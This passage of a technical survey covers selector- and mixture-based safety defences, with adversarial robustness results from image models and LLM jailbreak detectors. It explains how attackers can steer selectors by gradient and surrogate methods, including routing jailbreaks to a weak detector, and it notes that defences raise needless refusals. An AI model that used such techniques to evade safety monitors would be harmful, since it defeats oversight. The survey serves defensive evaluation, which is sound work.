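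Le and colleagues suggest that additional judges often add conflicting signals, but overfitting is probably also part of the explanation. A blend of four judges can reproduce any blend of three by giving one judge a weight of zero. If the search allowed zero weights, the larger blend could do worse only on prompts that were not used to set its weights. Each search used about 127 attacks, so it could easily have favoured weights that worked by chance.

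These blends bring only small gains, which shows that adding capable judges is not enough by itself. But they use the same weights for every prompt, so a selector that adapts to each input could still bring larger ones. Le and colleagues recommend the blend of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini for labelling data offline, but Singapore's live chatbots use a single lightweight judge that takes about 1.5 seconds per prompt.

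## When the attacker can see the selector

A selector that adapts to each input gives an attacker another target. Researchers have measured this mostly on image classifiers. They usually assume a *white-box* attacker, who knows every parameter of the system, including the selector's. The main measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of attacked images that the system still labels correctly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that such an attacker can make a small change to the image that either fools the expert the selector has chosen or makes the selector choose an expert that gets the image wrong. Their system, ADVMoE, splits each layer of ResNet-18, an image network, into two experts, and a small selector in each layer picks one.

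They first trained only the selectors on attacked CIFAR-10 images and left the experts undefended, which raised robust accuracy from 0% to 37.64%. Their breakdown implies that about 45% of the attacks produced a wrong label without changing any selector's choice, and about 18% produced a wrong label and changed a choice. When they then trained the experts on attacked images too, robust accuracy rose further, but the selectors became easier to mislead. Hardening a selector for one set of experts may therefore not protect it after the experts change, which matters to an operator who updates detectors separately.

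ADVMoE deals with this by updating the selectors and the experts alternately. Its robust accuracy was 51.83%, compared with 45.57% for the same mixture with ordinary adversarial training (training on attacked examples) and 50.13% for a full ResNet-18 with no experts.

An expert can also be weak before the attacker does anything. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a hard selector over four complete ResNet-18 networks. Partway through adversarial training, accuracy suddenly fell by more than 20 points on clean images and more than 10 on attacked ones. They attribute the drop to the selector, which had begun sending attacked images to a different expert that the training had left vulnerable. Their remedy also trains the second-ranked expert to give similar outputs before and after an attack. This raised robust accuracy from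 53.74% to 69.09% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

This remedy requires experts that can learn to resist attacks. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) tested a mixture of 48 experts on graph data and found that most were vulnerable, and that a selector is very likely to pick a vulnerable expert when too few are robust.

### What a gradient attack can see

White-box attacks usually follow a gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. FGSM takes a single step in the most damaging direction, and PGD takes many smaller ones. For a soft blend of two experts with outputs p₁ and p₂, scores s₁ and s₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, the gradient is

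∇(blend) = w₁∇p₁ + w₂∇p₂ + w₁w₂(p₁ − p₂)∇(s₁ − s₂)

The first two terms describe attacks through the experts, and the last describes an attack through the selector. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) derives a version for any number of experts. The last term is largest when the weights are equal and the experts disagree strongly, so that is when a blend is most sensitive to changes in the selector's scores.

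With hard selection, the gradient passes only through the chosen detector, so it contains no information about how to change the selector's choice. Ordinary gradient training can't learn through an argmax for the same reason. This can make an attack fail, but the selector can still be manipulated. Suppose detector 1 scores an attack 0.95, detector 2 scores it 0.20, and the selector favours detector 1 by 0.5. If each step of the attack reduces that lead by 0.1, the hard selector's output stays at 0.95 for five steps and drops to 0.20 on the sixth. An attacker can find those steps by replacing the argmax with a softmax while designing the attack, then using the result against the real system. The softmax blend falls gradually from 0.67 to 0.56 over the same six steps, so its gradient gives the attacker a useful direction at each one.

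When Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of attack, robust accuracy fell from 52.54% to 46.02% for a mixture with no defence and from 53.74% to 51.03% for a mixture with ordinary adversarial training. It fell only from 69.09% to 68.96% for the mixture with the hardened second-ranked expert. This makes sense because switching to the second-ranked expert does less harm if that expert is also robust.

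Even the smoothed attack was much weaker than it could have been. When Zhang and colleagues altered images to fool only the experts, the whole undefended system's accuracy on those images was 3.11%. An attack on the whole system could have made the same changes, so the figures of 52.54% and 46.02% mostly reflect weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that experts are more vulnerable than the selector, because attacks aimed at the selector left accuracy at 54.67%. But if they computed those attacks through the argmax, that figure could be too high too.

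A soft blend avoids this problem in principle because its gradients are smooth. Its designers can use them to train the selector and the experts together, and an attacker can use the same gradients. But they can still become very small. In the example, the factor w₁w₂(p₁ − p₂) is 0.19 when the weights are equal and 0.007 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. A softmax selector that puts almost all its weight on one expert can therefore hinder a gradient attack much as an argmax does, without being any safer.

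### Attacking a selector's confidence

Cui, Zhang and colleagues argue for hard selection in *Synergy-of-Experts* (SoE, 2022). SoE trains several image networks, each with a second output that estimates the probability the network has given to the correct label. The system then uses only the prediction from the network with the highest estimate. A perfect selector needs only one network to be right, while a majority vote fails when most of them are wrong.

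Real selectors make mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause more of them. Cui and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks to do this. One lowers the confidence of the chosen network, and the other widens the gap between a network's confidence score and the probability it gives to the correct label. When each pixel could change by up to 0.03 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the stronger attack reduced robust accuracy from 47.8% to 45.6%. The loss was at most 2.2 percentage points across the seven pixel-change limits they tested.

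They attribute this to the simple linear form of the confidence output. The result is the best direct evidence here that a hard selector can withstand an attack aimed at it, although each test used only 1,000 images. Their claim that SoE still beats the other methods is slightly too strong, because at a limit of 0.06 it scored 22.1% under the adaptive attack, while a competing ensemble scored 23.4% under the standard one.

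### Nine experts with soft weights

*Divided We Fall*, by Meymani and Razavi-Far, takes the opposite approach and blends nine complete ResNet-18 networks. One expert trains on clean images, four on FGSM attacks of random size, and four on PGD attacks with a random number of steps. The selector is a separate four-layer network that reads the raw pixels and outputs nine softmax weights. After training the experts individually, Meymani and Razavi-Far train the whole system together on batches that contain clean, FGSM and PGD versions of each image.

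The joint training minimises the error of the blended output. Jacobs and colleagues found that this kind of objective makes experts cooperate rather than specialise, so the experts here may have lost some of their initial specialities. The selector's weights would help show whether this happened, but Meymani and Razavi-Far do not report them.

The attacks follow gradients through the selector and all nine experts at once. The PGD attacks can change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

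| Test | Undefended ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 trained on PGD | SoE | ADVMoE | Divided We Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.35 | 87.99 | 81.69 | 88.27 | 91.19 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, limit 0.03 | 40.97 | 41.46 | 60.27 | 40.88 | 74.76 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, limit 0.09 | 11.00 | 9.78 | 25.74 | 16.40 | 41.24 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 50 steps | 36.95 | 58.26 | 62.31 | 44.01 | 64.37 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 100 steps, 3 restarts | 37.07 | 58.05 | 62.03 | 42.47 | 64.20 |
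| SVHN, clean | 95.95 | n/a | n/a | 88.88 | 92.35 |
| SVHN, FGSM, limit 0.03 | 63.03 | n/a | n/a | 41.69 | 74.88 |
| SVHN, PGD, 50 steps | 48.52 | n/a | n/a | 42.68 | 63.88 |
| SVHN, PGD, 100 steps, 3 restarts | 48.29 | n/a | n/a | 8.13 | 63.69 |

Divided We Fall is the most robust system in every test, and it is more accurate on clean images than the two hard-selection defences. Its lead over SoE is 14 points under FGSM at a limit of 0.03 but only about 2 under PGD. The PGD result for Divided We Fall varied by about 1 point over five training runs, and SoE had only one run.

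### Was it the soft weights?

Meymani and Razavi-Far attribute the differences between the systems mainly to architecture, because all the defended methods used the same backbone and evaluation. But the training also differed. Divided We Fall trained on PGD attacks with 10 to 50 steps and the same perturbation limit as in the tests, as well as on FGSM attacks of every size tested. ADVMoE trained on two-step PGD attacks. Only Divided We Fall first trained its experts separately.

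The amount of computation differs too. Chen and colleagues count 0.54 billion operations per image for a full ResNet-18 and 0.15 billion for ADVMoE. Nine full networks would use about 32 times as much computation as ADVMoE, so some of the improvement could come from size alone.

Two checks would require no new training. The first would give the nine trained experts equal weights, to measure what the selector contributes. The second would use only the expert with the largest weight for each image. This is somewhat unfair to hard selection, because the experts were trained as a blend, but a small drop in performance would suggest that soft weights matter little. Meymani and Razavi-Far leave these comparisons to future work because retraining many versions is computationally demanding, but only some of the comparisons need retraining.

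### Signs of a weak attack

The PGD attack also appears to have been weak. The undefended ResNet-18 kept 37% accuracy after 50 steps, while the undefended mixture in Chen and colleagues' tests fell to 0% with the same limit and number of steps. A single step of FGSM at 0.03 reduced the accuracy of SoE, ADVMoE and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 more than 50 steps of PGD did, even though PGD's slightly looser limit allowed every image that FGSM produced.

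ADVMoE's accuracy on SVHN declined gradually from 47.22% at 10 attack steps to 42.68% at 50, then fell to about 8% at 100. Accuracy did not collapse like this on CIFAR-10, so the 8% figure may be an error, but it could also mean that 50 steps were too few.

Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that their defence does not hide its gradients, because the attacks go through the whole system and its accuracy falls as the attacks get stronger. Both are good signs, but neither rules out a better attack. Their "adaptive PGD" adds little, because it is designed to average gradients over random variations in a defence, and the defence in Divided We Fall has no randomness when it runs. The attack therefore amounts to ordinary PGD with 100 steps.

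They did not run AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. Three teams' results for ADVMoE on CIFAR-10 show why AutoAttack would have helped.

| Tested by | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 80.15% | 51.83% | 45.13% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 76.83% | 58.67% | 44.17% |
| Meymani and Razavi-Far | 88.27% | 44.01% | n/a |

The PGD results differ by almost 15 points, while the two AutoAttack results differ by 1. The teams may have trained slightly different versions, but AutoAttack seems to be a much more stable measure.

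The choice of attack can also change how well a blend appears to work. Zhang and colleagues combined a robust mixture with a standard one, using fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Clean accuracy rose from 77.81% to 89.81%. Robust accuracy under PGD fell by only 1.3 points, to 67.81%, but under AutoAttack the blend scored 33.64%, compared with about 54% for the robust mixture alone. Training the two together raised the blend's accuracy under AutoAttack to 54.55% and its clean accuracy to 92.29%.

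On CIFAR-10, the defended mixtures that these two teams tested scored between 5 and 34 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. A similar drop would leave Divided We Fall between 30% and 59%, so it could be well ahead of ADVMoE or well behind it.

### Road scenes

In an earlier comparison, from December 2024, Pavlitska and colleagues tested soft selectors against plain ensembles of the same experts. They trained two experts to label every pixel of a traffic scene, one on urban roads and one on highways. A simple gate gave each expert a single weight, while a classwise gate gave each expert a separate weight for each type of object. Some versions also passed the blended output through an extra convolutional layer, a set of learned filters.

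The scores below measure how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They are for experts built on the DeepLabv3+ network. The universal attack adds the same pattern to every image.

| Combination | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 34.23 | 7.36 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 40.79 | 8.26 | 0.83 | 1.70 |
| Simple gate | 42.85 | 7.83 | 1.20 | 3.30 |
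| Simple gate, extra layer | 43.43 | 10.04 | 1.73 | 3.40 |
| Classwise gate | 44.35 | 9.38 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Classwise gate, extra layer | 44.26 | 13.01 | 2.78 | 1.10 |

The classwise gate with the extra layer was the most robust to FGSM and PGD but the least robust to the universal attack, where the simple gates did better than both ensembles. When the experts were built on a second type of network, the maximum ensemble was the best combination under the universal attack. Under PGD, even the best combination lost 94% of its score, so none would be usable.

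The extra layer also complicates the comparison, because it is not part of the selector and Pavlitska and colleagues did not add it to the ensembles. It accounts for much of the improvement under FGSM and PGD. Without it, the classwise gate still beat both ensembles under these attacks, but only by about 1 point under FGSM and by almost nothing under PGD.

### When sending an input to the wrong expert does little harm

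An attacker gains little by changing the selector's choice if the experts behave alike. Puigcerver and colleagues found that attacks on mixtures trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, often changed which experts processed an image, but that the mixtures were still more robust than ordinary networks using the same amount of computation. They take this as a sign that the experts are largely redundant.

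Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) use such redundancy in *Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense*. Their system blends five image networks and randomly swaps the selector's weights on each run, so an attacker has no fixed weights to target. They report that the swapping does not affect classification. If so, the selector was contributing very little, because it didn't matter which expert received which weight. In the tests by Lovett and colleagues, where the experts were real specialists, shuffling the weights made the blend worse than a single model.

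The system's robust accuracy under PGD was 54.72%, compared with 38.10% for a single network. But Han and colleagues tested it only against FGSM, PGD and two related attacks. They do not report an attack that averages gradients over many random swaps, which is the obvious way to attack a randomised selector.

A selector is more useful when its experts differ, but an attacker who controls it can then do more damage. Training every expert to resist attacks reduces this trade-off, as the hardened second-ranked expert did for Zhang and colleagues, and it doesn't make the experts identical.

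### What this means for language-model defences

Detectors for language models can differ enormously in how many attacks they catch. NeMoGuard recognised most jailbreaks, while ProtectAI v1 missed nearly all of them. An attacker who could make a hard selector send every jailbreak to ProtectAI v1 would therefore get nearly all of them past the system. Against RouteGuard, the attacker would only need to make the selector call no specialists.

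Researchers have already steered text selectors by altering the queries, but most of the language-model defences covered so far, including the hybrid defence, have not been tested against an adaptive attack on the selector. Leaving out the trained selector does not in itself protect a defence. The minimax blend has no trained selector, and it also did badly when attackers targeted its detectors.

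The percentages from image tests don't carry over to text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Attackers also rarely know every parameter of a deployed system. But some components are public, including the Llama Guard models in SafeRoute and the embedding model that AID cites, so part of a white-box attack is realistic.

An operator can estimate the worst case without designing an attack by assuming that the attacker fully controls the selector. For hard selection, the detection rate is then the share of known attacks that every available expert catches. If this is far below the system's normal detection rate, the defence depends heavily on attackers being unable to steer the selector. The calculation needs only the experts' existing outputs, but it leaves out new attacks that also fool the experts.

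With a blend, the operator can also set a minimum weight for each detector. Suppose two detectors give an attack 0.95 and 0.20, and neither weight can fall below 0.3. An attacker who controls the weights can lower the blended score only to 0.425, which still raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.4. But if the detectors give a harmless prompt the same two scores, even a perfect selector can't prevent the false alarm.

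## Testing safety selectors on attack types they have not seen

A selector can fail even when nobody targets it, because new kinds of attack appear after its training ends. Measuring this requires keeping whole categories of input out of the training data, as RouteGuard's test on new data sources did. It also requires comparing the selector with a fair alternative, and the choice of alternative can reverse the result.

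Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) examined both problems in *False Floors*, using selectors that choose which language model answers a request rather than which detector checks it. Their selector does hard selection, with the models as the experts. It predicts from the request how likely each model is to give a harmful answer, then sends the request to the model with the lowest predicted likelihood.

The same arithmetic can be used to compare a selector over detectors with a fixed choice of detector, counting missed attacks and false alarms instead of harmful answers. It is probably also hard to predict which detector will fail on an unfamiliar input. The harm rates do not carry over to detectors, because they depend on the models and requests tested.

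### Honest and hindsight baselines

Three reference points help to judge a selector:

- The *honest baseline* is the model with the lowest average harm on the training data. This is the best fixed choice as defined so far, and any operator could use it.
- The *hindsight baseline* is the model with the lowest average harm on the test data. No operator could use it, because finding it requires the test results.
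- The *perfect choice* picks a model separately for each request, and picks a safe one whenever there is one.

Suppose model A gave harmful answers to 10% of the training requests and model B to 14%. The test has 100 requests from a new category, which B handles much better than A.

| Rule | Harmful answers to 100 test requests |
|---|---|
| Honest baseline (always A) | 30 |
| Selector | 20 |
| Hindsight baseline (always B) | 12 |
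| Perfect choice | 5 |

The selector beats the honest baseline by 10 points and loses to the hindsight baseline by 8. Nothing in the training data indicated that B was the best choice, so a researcher who reported only the loss might mistakenly advise operators to drop the selector and always use B.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark for selectors over general-purpose models, defines its "Best Single" baseline as the model with the highest average accuracy "in hindsight". *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) proves that choosing the best model on the test data makes the gap between that model and the perfect choice look smaller, on average, than it is.

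The hindsight baseline can never have more harm on the test than the honest one, because it is the minimum over a set of models that includes the honest choice. Only the size of the gap is informative, and Bhatti and Vaddina split its expected value into two parts. One is luck, since the lowest of several noisy averages tends to lie below the best model's true average. The other is regret, because the model that did best in training may not be the best for the new requests. With k models, m training requests and n test requests, all drawn independently,

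luck ≤ √(ln k / 2n)

regret ≤ √(ln k / 2m) + 2Δ

where Δ is the largest change in any model's true harm rate between the training and test distributions. Under a random split Δ is zero, so both limits shrink as the data grow. With a new category, Δ can stay large however much data there is. The limits are too loose to predict the gap (for 44 models and about 79 test requests, luck alone could account for 0.155), but they explain why distribution shift can make it much larger.

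The perfect choice is also a poor target because learned selectors can fall far short of it. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four sets of questions. The perfect choice was 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, but the strongest learned selector gained only 1.4 to 2.6 points. Some of the remaining gap is luck, as with SafeRoute's oracle. Chen (2026), in *How Much of the Routing Gap Is Real?*, attributes 12% to 36% of the reported gap between selectors and the perfect choice to noise from scoring a single answer per model.

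### Gains and losses come only from diverted requests

A selector can do better or worse than a fixed model only on the requests that it *diverts*, meaning those it sends to a different model. Its excess harm compared with the fixed model is therefore

excess harm = share of requests diverted × average extra harm on those requests

In the example, the selector diverts 40 of the 100 requests from A to B. A would have answered 18 of them harmfully and B answers 8 harmfully, so the average extra harm is (8 − 18) / 40 = −0.25. The excess harm is 0.40 × (−0.25) = −0.10, which matches the 10-point gain in the table.

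When B is the baseline, the same selector diverts the other 60 requests to A. A answers 12 of these harmfully and B would have answered 4 harmfully, so the excess harm is 0.60 × 8/60 = 0.08. The selector behaves the same way in both comparisons, so whether its diversions look helpful or damaging depends on the baseline.

The identity also distinguishes a selector that diverts many requests, gaining on some and losing on others, from one that has the same average result but diverts almost none and is in practice a fixed choice.

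### Shrinking predictions towards their average

Bhatti and Vaddina control how readily their selector diverts requests with a technique called *shrinkage*. Let pᵢ(x) be the predicted probability that model i answers request x harmfully, and let p̄ᵢ be the average of that model's predictions. The selector gives model i the score

sᵢ(x) = λ pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ) p̄ᵢ

and picks the model with the lowest score. At λ = 1 it uses the full prediction for each request. At λ = 0 the scores no longer depend on the request, so the selector always picks the model with the lowest average prediction.

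Suppose A's average prediction is 0.20 and B's is 0.26. For one request the predictions are 0.35 for A and 0.15 for B. At λ = 1 the selector diverts the request to B. At λ = 0.2 the scores are

A: 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.230

B: 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.238

so the request stays with A. B wins only if λ is above about 0.23. The more the selector shrinks its predictions, the stronger the evidence about a particular request has to be before it overrides the models' general records.

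Shrinkage differs from soft aggregation. It mixes each model's prediction with that same model's average, and the selector still commits to one model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar categories in HELM Safety

The main test uses HELM Safety, part of the public Holistic Evaluation of Language Models project. It contains answers from 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. An answer counts as harmful if either of two judge models classifies it as harmful. For each of the 44 models, Bhatti and Vaddina trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the requests to predict which requests that model would answer harmfully.

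In five-fold cross-validation with random splits, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.856. Keeping all requests from a category in the same fold, so that the test categories were absent from training, lowered the average to 0.651.

With a random split, the classifier can learn which models tend to comply with each kind of request, much as the hybrid defence's selector could memorise the best expert for each dataset. Similarly, on general tasks, Li and colleagues found that the leading selectors scored close to a rule that uses the best model for each dataset. Learning these associations helps much less with a new category.

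The next table gives average harm with categories held out. For two, three and five models, Bhatti and Vaddina averaged over 200 random sets drawn from the 44 models. They picked the hindsight baseline separately on each test part.

| Models to choose from | Honest baseline | Hindsight baseline | Selector | Selector minus honest | Selector minus hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.187 | 0.223 | −0.007 | +0.036 |
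| 3 | 0.195 | 0.128 | 0.181 | −0.014 | +0.054 |
| 5 | 0.162 | 0.065 | 0.139 | −0.024 | +0.073 |
| 44 | 0.113 | 0.000 | 0.082 | −0.031 | +0.082 |

With two models, the selector reduces harm by 0.007 compared with a fixed baseline chosen without hindsight, but increases it by 0.036 compared with one chosen with hindsight. Hindsight therefore makes the fixed baseline look 0.043 better than it could be in practice. With all 44 models, each test part had at least one model that gave no harmful answers, so the hindsight baseline has zero harm and even a selector with perfect predictions could only tie with it.

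The gap is large because new categories often change which model is safer, and by a large margin. Across every possible pair of models, the one with the better training record did worse on the test requests in 21% of cases, by an average of 0.20. Multiplying these two figures gives a gap of about 0.042. Under random splits, the figures were 6% and 0.04, which give a gap of about 0.002.

The selector also does much better under random splits. With two models, it beats even the hindsight baseline by 0.024, and the baseline chosen without hindsight by about 0.027. An operator would have good reason to use it if they could be sure that no new categories would appear.

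### Why tuning ends in one fixed choice

The gain of 0.007 with held-out categories does not come from matching requests to models, since the tuned selector rarely used more than one model for the test requests. It did so in 0.5% of draws with two models and never with three or more, compared with 59% to 100% of draws under random splits, depending on how many models were available. With held-out categories, the median difference between the selector and the honest baseline is zero.

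When the held-out selector outperforms the honest baseline, it has usually chosen a different fixed model, because it ranks models by average predicted harm and the baseline ranks them by average observed harm. Choosing one fixed model by predicted harm accounts for 98.2% of the selector's gain with two models and all of it with more than two, so the comparison is almost entirely between two ways of picking a single model.

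This happens because Bhatti and Vaddina tuned λ on training data, and diverting requests on weak predictions tends to increase harm. Lowering λ prevents this increase mostly by reducing the number of diversions. With 44 models, lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 cut the share of diverted requests from 58.8% to 0.3%. Tuning set λ to 0 in four of the five parts with two models, and in all five parts with more than two.

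Bhatti and Vaddina also estimated how accurate the predictions would need to be by giving the selector artificial signals of known quality. At λ = 1, it needed an AUROC of about 0.79 with two models and 0.68 with 44 to match the honest baseline. The real predictions, at 0.651, fell short of both. With shrinkage, the requirement dropped to about 0.62 to 0.64, but a selector that close to break-even gains little from diverting anything.

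Better text features might change this. When Bhatti and Vaddina replaced word counts with an eight-billion-parameter embedding model, the AUROC with held-out categories rose to 0.690, just above the requirement for 44 models. They did not test a selector built on those features. AUROC also doesn't fully predict how well a selector performs, because it ignores the scale of each model's predictions. In simulations with three models at a fixed AUROC of 0.80, changing the shape of the score distributions moved the selector from 0.010 better than a hindsight baseline to 0.055 worse.

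The collapse also depends on the tuning rule. Each part of the data had a single λ for all the sets of models drawn in it, so a pair that would have benefited from diversions could not have its own value. When Bhatti and Vaddina let λ vary between sets, the selector occasionally used more than one model, and harm fell slightly.

Falling back on one model is reasonable when predictions are weak, but other selectors collapse to one model for reasons that have little to do with unfamiliar inputs. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, trained selectors on data where the smallest model was the correct choice 79.3% of the time. The selectors reached about 79.3% accuracy by almost always choosing that model, and changing the input features made almost no difference.

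Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied selectors that favour the most expensive model even when a cheaper one would do equally well. They split each model's score into its average over all queries and a part specific to the query, the same division that shrinkage uses. For three common types of selector, using the averages alone picked the expensive model in 93% to 99% of such cases. Using the query-specific parts alone picked it in 46% to 49%, close to chance. The selectors still favoured the expensive model when tested on their training queries, so distribution shift can't be the whole cause.

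*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five benchmarks and found that many reached very similar accuracy. If most of these methods mainly learn which models are good in general, a more elaborate design will not help much.

### One large effect and several small ones

HELM provides the strongest evidence for Bhatti and Vaddina's argument, but much of the effect comes from one category, copyright, which accounts for 100 of the 393 requests. For two-model sets, holding out categories widened the gap between the baselines by 0.041 more than a random split did. Without the copyright requests, that difference was 0.011.

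The results also depend on the judge, especially with many models. With all 44 models, the gap was 0.113 when an answer counted as harmful if either judge labelled it so, but 0.012 under the GPT judge alone. With two models, the corresponding gaps were 0.043 and 0.030. With 44 models, the selector's advantage over the honest baseline disappeared under the GPT judge.

Bhatti and Vaddina then measured the gap on every other suitable safety dataset they had, using rules they had logged beforehand, though the log has no independent timestamp. The table covers sets of two models. "Possible gain" is how much the perfect choice would reduce harm compared with the honest baseline.

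| Dataset | Gap, groups held out | Gap, random split | 95% interval for the difference | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM harmful requests | 0.0454 | 0.0026 | 0.0329 to 0.0491 | 0.0797 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.0076 | 0.0036 | 0.0007 to 0.0098 | 0.0192 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.0053 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 to 0.0055 | 0.0431 |
| HarmBench | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | −0.0002 to 0.0023 | 0.0617 |
| HELM XSTest | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | −0.0013 to 0.0035 | 0.0084 |
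| HELM SimpleSafetyTests | 0.0064 | 0.0074 | −0.0041 to 0.0047 | 0.0106 |
| XSTest, human labels | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | −0.0027 to 0.0008 | 0.0018 |

Three of the seven datasets passed the preregistered test, which required the whole interval to be above zero. HarmBench also passed a permutation test added later. The last three datasets had little room for an effect, because some of the models never gave a harmful answer. The seven datasets are not independent, since several share models or requests. Bhatti and Vaddina had predicted a gap of at least 0.02 on AIR-Bench, but the measured gap was about a quarter of that.

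HarmBench is the most relevant dataset for new attack types because it groups requests by attack method, with 16 methods in all, while the other datasets group them by subject or a similar property. The hindsight baseline is only a small problem there. Choosing the best model for every request would reduce harm by 0.062, but most of that gain would require knowing how each model responds to each particular request. Bhatti and Vaddina's figures imply that a selector that knew only the attack method and the best model for it would reduce harm by about 0.010.

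Choosing the baseline in hindsight also did no harm in the benchmark that explicitly defined it that way. Bhatti and Vaddina reanalysed Li and colleagues' published results with 20 models and found that the "Best Single" model was the same whether they chose it with or without the test data, even when they held out whole datasets, because one model was consistently best on average.

### When one model is already nearly perfect

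AgentDojo tests whether AI agents obey instructions planted in the results of the tools they use. After removing incomplete data, Bhatti and Vaddina had results for 28 configurations of models and defences on 478 scenarios. The safest configuration failed in one scenario and the next safest in five.

This leaves almost nothing for a selector to gain. In a smaller set of five configurations, a perfect choice would have reduced harm by 0.018 compared with the honest baseline. The predictions there had an AUROC of 0.884, far better than on HELM, but tuning still set λ to 0 every time. Accurate predictions help little when one expert is already right almost everywhere. Bhatti and Vaddina consider this the main gap in their evidence, because they found no agent data in which several models had serious but different weaknesses.

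Their selector also had to pick a model before the agent started work, so it could not see the injection, which arrived later in a tool result. A selector over detectors need not share this handicap, because a detector can wait and read that result. Bhatti and Vaddina tested how much waiting might help by predicting harm from the agent's record at different steps. When they held out user tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.722 just before the injection appeared to 0.808 once it was visible. When they also held out attack families, it was 0.705 before and 0.703 after, so the improvement had depended on having seen similar attacks in training.

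### Choosing a defence for each model

In May 2026, another study looked at a different kind of selection. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, chose one jailbreak defence for each model instead of choosing an expert for each input. (Helm is a surname and has nothing to do with the HELM benchmark.)

Their defences are short examples placed before the user's prompt, each showing an attack and a refusal. They tried 220 examples on each of 23 development models and recorded which one worked best for each model. To defend a new model, they asked it a set of test questions, converted its answers into embeddings, and found the development model whose answers were most similar. They then gave the new model the example that had worked best for that development model.

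On 15 models that had received every development model's defence, this method reduced the attack success rate by 0.276. Using the best single defence for all 15 reduced it by 0.282. Both figures come from a judge that looks for common refusal phrases. With a language model as the judge, both reductions were 0.150.

Matching defences to models did better than 16 of the 17 candidate defences, so an operator who picked one of them without knowing the results would probably have done worse. The best single defence is a hindsight baseline, because Helm and colleagues identified it from its results on the same 15 models, so it doesn't show that matching is pointless. They did not compare matching with a single defence chosen without those results, such as the one with the best average record across the development models.

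Some evidence suggests that similarity helps. Across 51 models, the nearest neighbour's defence reduced attack success by more than a random development model's defence did, by 3.8 points under the keyword judge and 1.4 points under the language-model judge. But matching may have limited room to help, because one example was the best choice for about 40% of the models. In a second experiment, with 100 versions of one model that differed only in their system prompts, the nearest neighbour's advantage over a random development model's defence was one point.

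The test also measures transfer to new models, not new attacks, since Helm and colleagues chose and tested the defences on the same 11 categories of harmful request. The defences made models refuse much more often in general. With its own best example, the average development model complied with 41% of harmless prompts, down from 73%, under the keyword judge. On attacks not used to choose the examples, attack success fell by roughly as much as unnecessary refusals rose.

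### What a fair test needs

Bhatti and Vaddina recommend declaring which groups a test will hold out, choosing the baseline on training data, reporting hindsight results separately and publishing the result for every request. For a selector over detectors, a full protocol would need a few more steps:

1. **Hold out whole groups.** Attack methods are the most relevant groups for detectors, followed by harm categories and data sources. Results from a random split should appear beside the held-out ones, because the difference shows how much the selector relies on familiar categories.

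2. **Make every choice on training data.** This applies to the baseline, λ, the blending weights and the alarm threshold. The tuning should hold out whole groups as well. A λ tuned on random splits would probably be too high for a new category, and the selector would then divert many requests on the strength of poor predictions.

3. **Include fixed combinations among the baselines.** Sending a fixed share of requests to each of several models at random can't produce less harm on average than always using the best of them. Detectors are different, because a fixed blend of their scores can beat every detector in it, as the average of two classifiers did in the AID experiments. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that no single defence was always best but that well-chosen fixed combinations worked well. A learned selector needs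 to beat a combination of that kind.

4. **Report how often the selector departs from the fixed choice, and what happens when it does.** For a blend, the equivalent test is to replace the weights for each input with their training averages. If the results hardly change, the selector is adding little.

5. **Count false alarms.** On HELM, the model with the least harm refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. Researchers should therefore compare a selector with its baselines at the same false-alarm rate.

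6. **Check how much the result depends on a few groups.** Removing one group at a time exposed the influence of copyright on HELM. Changing which categories shared a test part also moved the two-model gap there between 0.026 and 0.045. If researchers pick the best of several selectors or baselines on the test data, their confidence intervals must allow for that choice. In one of Shihab and colleagues' tests, doing so widened the interval for the perfect choice's gain from between 6.6 and 13.6 points to between 1.6 and 18.1.

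7. **Publish each expert's result on every input, with its group.** Other researchers can then repeat the comparison with a different baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for a published evaluation of a safety selector that included such data and found none, so outsiders can't yet re-score systems such as SafeRoute in this way.

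## How signals and selectors drift when inputs change

A test on held-out attack types can show that a selector has become worse without showing why. The decline has four main causes. A signal can change its meaning, the experts' confidence scores can stop being comparable, the selector may have learned to recognise its training datasets instead of the experts' strengths, and the experts can change after the selector's training ends. Much of the evidence comes from general-purpose language models and image networks, so it is a better guide to how a selector can fail than to how often a deployed defence would fail.

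### Entropy that falls in one model and rises in another

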